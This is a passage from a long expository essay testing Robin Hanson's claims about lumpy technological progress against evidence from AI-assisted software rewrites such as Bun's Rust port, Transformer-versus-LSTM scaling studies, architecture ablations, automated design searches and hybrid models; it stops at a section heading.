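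The George Washington Bridge is the one case in which a better theory produced a much better version of something familiar. Its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record. The theory showed that the weight and tension of the cables would hold a long bridge steady, so the roadway could be thinner and needed none of the usual trusses. Designers then applied the idea to lighter bridges. One of them, over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State, twisted itself apart in a moderate wind in November 1940, four months after it opened. The theory described how the cables and the roadway carried loads, but not how a moving roadway interacts with the air. Hanson has this kind of mistake in mind, though the theory had also made possible a gain that would have taken decades of small changes.

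#### What the study can support

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar technologies. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14 percent of a trend's total progress, which fits Hanson's expectation that progress is not very lumpy.

The frequency of large jumps also depended heavily on what was measured. The researchers separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, which is closer to the purpose of the activity, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Sixteen trends in features contained 32 large jumps, while six trends in performance contained none. It is easier to push one feature to an extreme than to improve everything that makes a product worth having. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about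 five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and its owners sold it to lay cables. If general intelligence resembles overall performance more than a single feature, this favours Hanson's view, although six trends are weak evidence.

The study provides less evidence about how well redesigns work, because it counts records and a failed redesign never sets one. Estimating the odds for a team that starts over would require data on failed attempts as well as successes. Grace also asks whether technologies with more parts improve more smoothly, which would bear directly on Hanson's first premise. She finds the idea intuitive, but the eight trends closest to basic physics, where one would expect few parts and many jumps, were not especially prone to jumps.

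Measuring jumps in years also hides large steps in fast-moving fields. If the efficiency of some kind of software triples every year, a sudden hundredfold gain would put it only about four years ahead of the trend. That is too little for the study to list even as a moderate jump, though Hanson named a factor of 100 as a result that would count against him. A ten-year jump would require a gain of about 59,000 times. This limitation applies to the study's two AI trends. Chess programs improved very smoothly. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012 and converted much of the field to neural networks, came out only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years long.

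Sudden jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A new design may therefore matter more for the later improvements it makes possible than for its first result.

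### Why programmers feared the rewrite

Experienced programmers long advised against rewriting software from scratch, although it seems easy because there is nothing to demolish. Their standard example was Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web. In 1998 Netscape abandoned its existing code and began writing a new browser. In April 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called this decision "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make" (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). Netscape released version 4 in 1997 and version 6 in late 2000, with no version 5 in between, and Microsoft took most of its users in those three years.

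Spolsky argues that old code contains knowledge. It looks messy because it is full of odd little additions, many of which fix a problem that a user once ran into. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, likens these fixes to scar tissue, which a rewrite cuts out and then has to grow back. Usually nobody has a list of them, so a programmer who starts over, much like Hanson's city planner, will rediscover the details by getting them wrong.

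This gets worse with time, because the old program keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite usually goes. A team expects to need nine months. By then the old program has gained new features, which the team must add to the new one, and the same thing happens again at fifteen months. With luck and a ban on new features, they finish in about eighteen months.

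Netscape's new code, however, later became the basis of Firefox, which from 2004 won back a large share of users from Microsoft. The rewrite ruined the company's position but produced a better foundation. Whether it was worth starting over depends on how long one is willing to wait and who bears the losses in the meantime.

### The rewrites of 2026

In 2026 AI systems made rewriting software much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one case in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory by hand. They sometimes forgot to, or released the same memory twice, and Bun leaked memory or crashed. Rust, another language, automates much of this memory management, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining errors before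 the program can run.

Sumner had ruled out a rewrite. He estimated that it would take three engineers who knew the code well a year, during which they could not fix or add anything else. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, which owns Bun. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide that matched each pattern in the old language to one in the new, and tried it on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files. For each piece, one copy wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. The translated code did not work at first. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided up and fixed. They then worked on passing Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written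 in. On one system there were about 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

The new Bun is 2 to 5 percent faster than the old one. In a test that packages the same project 2,000 times, it uses 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. Sumner also reports 19 new bugs, all since fixed. Most came from lines of code that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line both carried out a step and checked that it had worked. Rust removes such checks from the finished program, so the step was removed too. Anthropic now ships the new version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

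GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, more cautiously rewrote the program behind its Copilot coding agent one component at a time, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The rewrite moved the program from TypeScript to Rust so that other software could include it directly, and took 128 separate changes according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. Engineer's Codex, citing Toub's account, reports that the new code has over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months, roughly $120,000 for the AI and three weeks of Toub's own time. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year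 or two.

Sumner had instead chosen to translate everything at once because, in his experience, a half-translated program needs a lot of temporary code to connect the two halves. Both this method and piece-by-piece replacement worked, so the choice between them apparently matters less when engineers know exactly what each piece should do.

The TypeScript compiler, which checks TypeScript code for errors, followed the same pattern with much more human labour. Microsoft had no full written specification for the language, so the compiler's behaviour was in effect the specification. DongYoon Kang, an independent developer, tried to write a compatible checker in Rust and abandoned the project in 2024. In March 2025 Microsoft announced that it was translating its own compiler into Go. The team chose Go largely because they could keep the structure of the existing code, whereas Rust would have required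 a redesign. The new compiler checked a program of 1.5 million lines in 7.5 seconds instead of 78. The team achieved this tenfold gain by keeping the design, changing the language it was written in and doing more of the work in parallel.

### A port is not a redesign

All of these projects were *ports*, which translate a program into another language while keeping its behaviour and often its architecture. Sumner called his a "mechanical port" and wanted code that anyone who knew the old version would recognise. Danjou thinks Spolsky's warning against starting over is still right, and that people applied it to ports only because porting and starting over both used to take a year.

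The difference between porting a program and redesigning it is decisive for Hanson's argument. Someone who ports a program does not have to predict which changes are good, because the old program already gives the right answer in every case. Failed tests also show which part is wrong. Simon's burglar could open the faulty safe because each dial clicked separately, and Bun's engineers had over a million checks that gave similar feedback. A redesign changes the behaviour or the architecture on purpose, so comparing it with the old program no longer shows whether a difference is a mistake or an improvement.

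Even a port is only as reliable as its tests. *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*, from menow.fr, summarises Anthropic's account of moving the service that other companies use to access Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. In April about 98 percent of the tests passed, but when engineers sent real requests through both versions, the results matched for only about a quarter of them. The engineers also found more than a hundred checks that had become weaker in translation. The comparison continued for months.

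Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tried something closer to a redesign. In *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, Buntz (2026) reports that the company's agents set out to build a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code in about six days. The browser could display Google's home page, though it relied on some existing components. Gregory Terzian, who helps to maintain one of those components, called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. The agents could check whether pages displayed properly, but they had no check for whether the design would still work as the browser grew. Newer AI systems would no doubt do better, but they would also need some way to judge this.

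Redesigns from scratch can succeed. Dropbox, which keeps people's files the same on all their devices, spent about four years replacing its syncing program and released the new one in 2020. Its engineers changed how the program represents files, which made many of the old faults impossible. They could make such a large change because the goal is easy to state. Whatever people do to their files, every device must end up with the same ones, and nothing may be lost. A computer can generate any number of edit sequences and check the results against that goal without comparing them with the old program's.

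Cheap rebuilding helps a designer only if they have a test like that to recognise a better design. Suppose one new design in ten is better than the old one, and each costs $165,000 to build, as Bun did. Then 22 attempts, for about $3.6 million, give a 90 percent chance of at least one improvement. If only one in 10,000 is better, the same chance requires about 23,000 attempts and $3.8 billion.

### Where minds have a test

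A port of an AI model is easy to check. Engineers can rewrite the code that runs the model, give both versions the same text and compare the numbers they output. The new code may make the model cheaper or faster to run, but it doesn't change the model's architecture or content.

The nearest equivalent to Dropbox's test for a new architecture is to train the model and measure how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. The score does not depend on how any earlier model worked, so it can show that a new design is better, not just equivalent. Go has an even better test because every game has a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero's designers could simplify the program so drastically because they could find out from a few days of matches whether the result was stronger.

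General ability has no such complete test. A model can predict text slightly better on average and still be worse at something that matters. Developers therefore also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and some now use benchmarks to guide rewrites of ordinary software. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate OpenAI's coding agent Codex from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They guided later revisions by scores on public benchmarks instead of requiring an exact match. This lets the new version improve on the original, but only on what the benchmarks measure. Anthropic's experience with its own port suggests how much a good score can miss, and nobody can compare an old and a new version of a mind on all the work it might do in the future.

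The other difference is cost. Bun's tests could run as soon as the code existed, whereas a new architecture has no learned abilities until someone trains it, and training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost no one could afford even 22 attempts. Developers instead try new designs on small models and rely on the better design at small scale remaining better at large scale.

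## Controlled experiments on the design of language models

Hanson proposed building systems with different architectures and measuring how much the architecture contributes. Researchers now do this with language models. They train two models that differ in one respect and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The *compute-equivalent gain* of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance, so a gain of 2 means half the compute. Most changes to a language model's design have gains below 2. The main exception is the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the Transformer.

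### How the LSTM and the Transformer work

The *LSTM* (long short-term memory) dates from 1997 and was the standard architecture for language before the Transformer. It is a *recurrent* network, which processes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers, its state, which has to represent everything in the text so far. At each step the network updates every number c in that list:

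new c = f × old c + i × g

Here g is the new information, and f and i are "gates", values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its previous output. The gate f sets how much of the old number the network keeps. If f stays at 0.99, about 37 percent of a stored number is left after 100 tokens and less than 1 percent after 500.

A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available instead of compressing them into one state. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to get a matching score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to calculate a weighted sum of the values. If three earlier tokens have scores of 3, 0 and 0, the standard conversion gives them weights of about 91, 4.5 and 4.5 percent. After this operation, called *attention*,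 a small ordinary network processes each token separately, and the model repeats both steps in each layer.

Attention can use a token 5,000 places back as easily as the previous one. It also lets a computer process all the tokens of a training text at the same time, whereas an LSTM has to finish each step before starting the next. But attention has to compare every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples this part of the work.

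*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a further trade-off. Recurrent networks have trouble recalling exact details of a long text because their state is small, while transformers have trouble tracking something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable after a long series of updates.

### A redesign or a recombination?

The Transformer's main parts had already worked elsewhere, although its designers removed the recurrent core that most language researchers had relied on. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. *Residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output and so make deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range, appeared in 2016. The designers also kept the usual training method and the standard plan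 for a translation program, in which one network encodes the sentence and another writes the translation.

Much of the earlier design survived, so this was not a redesign from scratch in Hanson's sense. The designers removed one central part and gave its job to another that had previously played a supporting role. Changing a few things at once was also the best policy in Kauffman and Levin's travelling-salesman experiments.

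Developers have since revised the first version by moving the normalisation, changing how the model represents word order, and replacing the function that each unit applies to its result.

### What single changes are worth

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these later changes by *ablation*, removing or reverting one part of a system to see what it contributed. They used a very small Transformer (3.6 million parameters). For each version, they tried several sizes of training step and recorded how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

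| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise before each layer | Normalise after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Encoding used in the first Transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
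| Any common schedule for shrinking the training steps | Another common schedule | Under 1.05 |

They then reverted four things at once (the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word order and the schedule) to make a "Retro" Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplication predicts 21.7. Both figures include the same measured step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, so the shortfall comes from the four later changes.

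Gundlach and colleagues call such gains *sub-multiplicative*. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Judging the modern engine by that comparison would overstate its advantage.

Suppose an old design needs 100 units of compute, either of two changes alone reduces this to 90, and both together reduce it to 50. Removing either change from the new design raises the compute needed from 50 to 90, so each change appears to improve efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying these factors gives 3.24, but the true combined gain is a factor of 2. Adding only one of the changes to the old design would have reduced compute by just 10 percent. So when changes are tested by removing them one at a time from the new design, a combined gain smaller than the product of the individual gains means that the changes are worth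 more together than apart.

That supports Hanson's second premise, that the value of a change depends on the other parts. But the interaction is fairly mild, because a badly matched part wasted compute but did not stop the model from learning. The size of the interaction is also uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, the four changes gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and the whole step from the LSTM gave 5.9.

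### A gain that grows with compute

To see whether these gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained each architecture at a range of sizes and fitted the best results to a simple formula:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

C is the compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could get below. Each architecture has its own constants, A and α, and a larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

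The two Transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, and the later changes multiply efficiency by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the higher of two loss levels, and 29 times as much to reach the lower one. The fitted curves imply that this ratio roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and that at the compute levels of 2017 the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer therefore gives a *scale-dependent gain*, an improvement whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used.

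Gundlach and colleagues identify one other gain of this kind, which does not involve the architecture. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any additional compute for more parameters. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, using a model named Chinchilla, found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. With a budget of 10^22 calculations, the older advice leads to a model with about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of training text. The newer rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, leads to about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Following the older advice wastes more compute as the budget grows.

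They then extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023.

| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch to the Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes included | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, so that a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total, and the switch to the Transformer alone 72 percent. The last factor combines the measured gains from later changes with a doubling for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. That doubling comes from other studies, and Gundlach and colleagues say that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may also bring gains that depend on scale.

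If the reconstruction is roughly right, progress in the architecture of language models has been very lumpy, with one change contributing far more than all the others combined. Yudkowsky expected this pattern and Hanson did not.

### One discovery, many years of gains

A single large advance of this kind does not necessarily cause a sudden jump in efficiency. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If nobody had discovered anything after 2017 and developers had only bought more compute at that rate, each year's models would have had a larger lead over an LSTM trained with the same compute. Measured efficiency would have risen smoothly, as though engineers were making steady improvements.

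Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of a single sequence of ever larger Transformers grows by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not grow at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones.

The same dependence on scale makes a large discovery less likely to cause a local explosion. A small team that invented the Transformer in secret would have had perhaps an 8-fold advantage at the scale of Gundlach's smallest experiments. It would have needed as much compute as the largest companies to increase that advantage to a factor of hundreds.

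Gains that depend on scale also make new designs harder to judge from trials on small models. A small trial of the Transformer would have shown that it was better but greatly understated its advantage. Another design might even perform worse than existing designs at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers who relied on the cheap trials that weaken Hanson's fourth premise would then wrongly reject it.

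### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest model in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and worked with passages of 128 tokens. Reaching the amounts of compute used in 2023 meant extending the curves by a factor of about 100,000, so a modest error in the slopes greatly changes the result. If the difference between the slopes is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 calculations. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in each case. The factor for balancing parameters and data comes from a formula, not an experiment, and it assumes that developers followed the older advice.

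The comparison also depends on one kind of LSTM, with a single layer and no refinements from after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results. But they found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning how to scale Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. However, they counted calculations rather than time. LSTMs make poor use of chips that do many calculations at once, so their practical disadvantage was probably larger than the one measured.

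A modernised LSTM does much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared their own design, xLSTM, with the Transformer architecture of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They did 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer with the same training compute, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The best xLSTM for a given amount of compute was also larger than the best Transformer, because its recurrent layers need fewer calculations than attention and leave more compute for the rest of the model.

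xLSTM's developers have an interest in the result, and a newer Transformer might have done better than Llama 2's design. Still, the experiment changes how one should read Gundlach's gap. The version of xLSTM in these tests can process many tokens at once during training, and like a Transformer it alternates its memory layers with small ordinary networks. It is a recurrent network inside a plan that looks much like the Transformer's. The factor of 352 therefore measures the distance between two complete packages, and a good deal of it may come from parts other than attention.

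### How few modifications help

Researchers have published many changes to the Transformer, nearly all with evidence that they improve it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes at Google and tested them under the same conditions, with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. They found that most made no meaningful difference.

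The modifications that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that made the model bigger or slower. Several others that helped came from the same codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that their success depended on details nobody had written down. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, was among those that did poorly. To check that they had not misunderstood the methods, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

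In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline) and scored each on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

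Six modifications appeared to help, six appeared to do harm, and seven were too close to the baseline to tell. With 19 tests at the usual 5 percent error rate, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one useless change looks significant. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score by 0.9 points. HybridNorm raised it by 0.7 points, but training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

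The harmful changes had much larger effects than the helpful ones. Replacing the step that makes attention weights add up to 1 lowered the model's score by 16 points but made its loss only 2.4 percent worse than the baseline's, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed most of the damage. Geneticists find a similar pattern of small improvements and mostly harmful large effects in the rare and common variants that affect human cognition.

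The larger test, at 3 billion parameters, was less discouraging than the headline result. Seven of the more promising variants completed training, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their ranking changed a great deal from the smaller size, and the variant that did best at the larger size had not clearly beaten the baseline at the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so some of the variants' lead may be luck.

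Both studies held all other settings fixed, which makes the comparison fair but penalises any change that needs matching changes elsewhere. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, but Zhao and colleagues report that 23 still fell short. Neither study searched for changes that help only in combination. Their results show that few single changes to a well-adjusted design improve it much, but not how much a new design could improve on it.

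### Automated searches for new designs

AI systems can now look for those combinations themselves. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that uses language models to propose an architecture, write the code, train it and analyse the result. ASI-Arch worked on *linear attention*, a family of designs that replace the Transformer's growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size memory, so that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

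The search began with 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat the starting design, DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 percent on 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet's 51.04. Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

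That is a small gain for 20,000 hours of processor time, and several details make it less impressive. The baseline was another linear-attention design, not a standard Transformer. In training, the five finalists processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and used considerably more memory, so they received more computing time for the same amount of text. Their average gain was 0.77 points on the kinds of test that had guided the search and 0.29 on new ones. Xu and colleagues also stress that the number of successful designs, which reached 105, rose steadily with the number of experiments. But a rising count of designs that pass a test does not show that the best design keeps improving.

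Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the components of each design by origin. In the 105 successful designs, about 49 percent of components came from published research, 45 percent from the system's earlier experiments, and under 7 percent were original. The less successful designs contained more original ideas. This fits Hanson's report that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones, although a system that receives summaries of about 100 papers will tend to reuse their ideas.

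A newer search used far fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems, and let them share results. Over 80 rounds, the copies trained and tested 63 designs of 150 million parameters. Liu and colleagues then trained the winner at 1.3 billion parameters, with the same compute as its rivals. It scored 54.5 percent on common-sense reasoning, while the design the copies started from scored 52.7 and two older designs of the same family scored 53.7 and 53.9.

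The best design in the search came from a series of small changes by several agents. The first added a second, simpler memory, and two others adjusted how it worked. The next version updated the main memory before the new one, which improved text prediction but worsened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent studied that failure and reversed the order, which produced the best design. Similarly, Lenski's digital organisms sometimes went through a harmful mutation just before an improvement, though here the agent knew why it was making the change.

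Neither search tried to design a model from scratch. Liu's agents could change only the memory, while the number of layers, their width and the rest of the design stayed fixed. ASI-Arch had more freedom, but it worked mainly by modifying its own best earlier designs. The searches show that AI can do this kind of gradual work with little human help, but not what would happen if the agents had the freedom and compute to replace the whole design.

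### Hybrids of the two designs

The best-tested alternative to the standard Transformer at large scale is Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It closely follows their earlier Transformer, Olmo 3, but replaces three out of every four attention layers with recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet.

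The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 2 and 1.5. After this first stage of training, the hybrid was slightly worse at programming and general question answering, but after a second stage on selected data it led in every broad category. It also did much better on very long texts, scoring 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens. The two models differed in a few other settings, so the architecture may not account for all of the difference in results.

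In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues trained models of both architectures with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, keeping everything else the same. As the models grew, loss fell at about the same rate for both, with no clear difference like the one between the LSTM and the Transformer. The hybrid did better because it had a lower constant in the formula for how loss depends on training data, 83.7 against 94.9. Loss falls so slowly as data increases that the other architecture would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make up this 12 percent difference. They projected that it would need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. At a budget of 10^22 calculations, however, the projected difference in loss is within the margin of error.

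One of their tests shows interdependence unusually clearly. The model has to follow a series of changes to a set of pointers and then look up the item that one of them points to, which requires both tracking and exact recall. Pure Transformers and pure recurrent networks got worse as the task got harder, while the hybrid remained almost perfect. The hybrid's recurrent layers differ from the usual version by a factor of 2 in one term of a formula, which allows them to reverse the sign of what they have stored. Without that factor, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version of the task fell to 57 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing a binary digit.

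Combining two kinds of layer therefore produced an ability that neither had alone, and a tiny detail determined whether the combination worked. Merrill and colleagues' theory predicted both results, so Hanson's third premise, that no theory predicts the joint effect of many changes, is not true of every part of a language model. The theory covers precisely defined tasks, and it cannot yet predict how much a new design will improve a model's knowledge or judgement.

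Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear also mix attention with recurrent layers. If such hybrids replace the pure Transformer, they will keep most of its design and roughly halve the cost of training. That is much less than the factor of 100 that would let one group get far ahead of the others.

### The bet on a new paradigm

Some prominent researchers think that no modification of this kind will be enough. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes several of them. Before leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling" and that the field now needs new research ideas.

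LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a system that learns how the world works by observation and can predict the results of an action before taking it. His architecture, JEPA, converts what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that instead of every word or pixel. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims to build such models for general use. In an early demonstration, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. Other companies concentrate on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error.

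Their best evidence is how little experience people need to learn. The article's writer passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a learner driver has already spent about 16 years seeing and moving, and Waymo's cars have to be far safer than someone who has just passed a test. But even a much smaller gap would mean that better ways of learning exist. The comparison does not show whether those ways depend on one missing idea or on many evolved details.

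The record of scaling counts against them, and the article says it shows little sign of ending. The AI researcher Rich Sutton used the name "the Bitter Lesson" for the observation that general methods with more computation usually beat attempts to build in human ideas about thinking. A rival paradigm also has to beat language models that keep improving while it develops. And the new approaches often differ less from existing models than they appear to. V-JEPA 2 changes what the network learns to predict, but it is built from Transformer layers and keeps much of the existing design.

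Claims of a "post-Transformer" design also need care because the models being compared may differ in generality. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway, solved almost 30 percent of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. An entry-level OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the running cost. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, reproduced the result. The OpenAI model can also write, program and answer questions, and part of its running cost comes from that generality. The comparison measures running cost, not training compute, so it can't be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Pathway plans to build versions with up to 600 billion parameters, which would be a better test.

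For a new text model, that test is fairly simple. Developers can train it and a good Transformer at several sizes, as Beck and colleagues did with xLSTM, and see whether the gap between them widens with size. A world model is harder to assess because it doesn't predict text and so has no loss in common with a language model. Its developers would have to compare the two on practical tasks, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar room, and count all the compute and experience each had used.

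## Changing the design of a model that is already trained

Most comparisons of architectures train each design from scratch, so its parts can adapt to one another. Altering a trained network more directly tests Hanson's second premise, that the value of a change depends on the other parts. If the parts depend heavily on each other, removing or replacing one should do a lot of damage.

### Removing layers

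A Transformer passes a list of numbers for each token through its layers, and each layer adds its own results to that list:

output of a layer = input + attention result + feed-forward result

The feed-forward result comes from the small ordinary network that follows attention. To delete a layer, researchers leave out both the attention result and the feed-forward result and pass the layer's input straight to the next layer.

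Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, and swaps did less harm than deletions. The first layer was indispensable, and in one family of models, swapping the last two layers was also disastrous.

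Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections (the "input" term in the formula above) explain much of this robustness. When a layer is missing, the rest of the sum remains. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes supporting evidence from older experiments, in which image networks with residual connections kept working after losing a layer and networks without them did not. Engineers had introduced these connections for another reason, and apparently made the layers less interdependent as a side effect.

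When part of a trained model is disabled, other parts make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer often caused another to compensate, and usually affected only a few later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is real but incomplete.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested which layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend on which by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half barely changed them, even though it affected the model's output about as much. The later layers seem to make separate adjustments to the same prediction, while the earlier ones build on each other's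 output. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of later layers across model sizes, training methods and levels of task difficulty.

The two operations inside a layer, attention and the feed-forward network, also differ in how much a trained model depends on them. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that skipping about a third of the layers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cut its average score from 54.3 to 41.3. Skipping only the attention in a third of the layers cut the score to 52.4.

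### Abilities that do not survive

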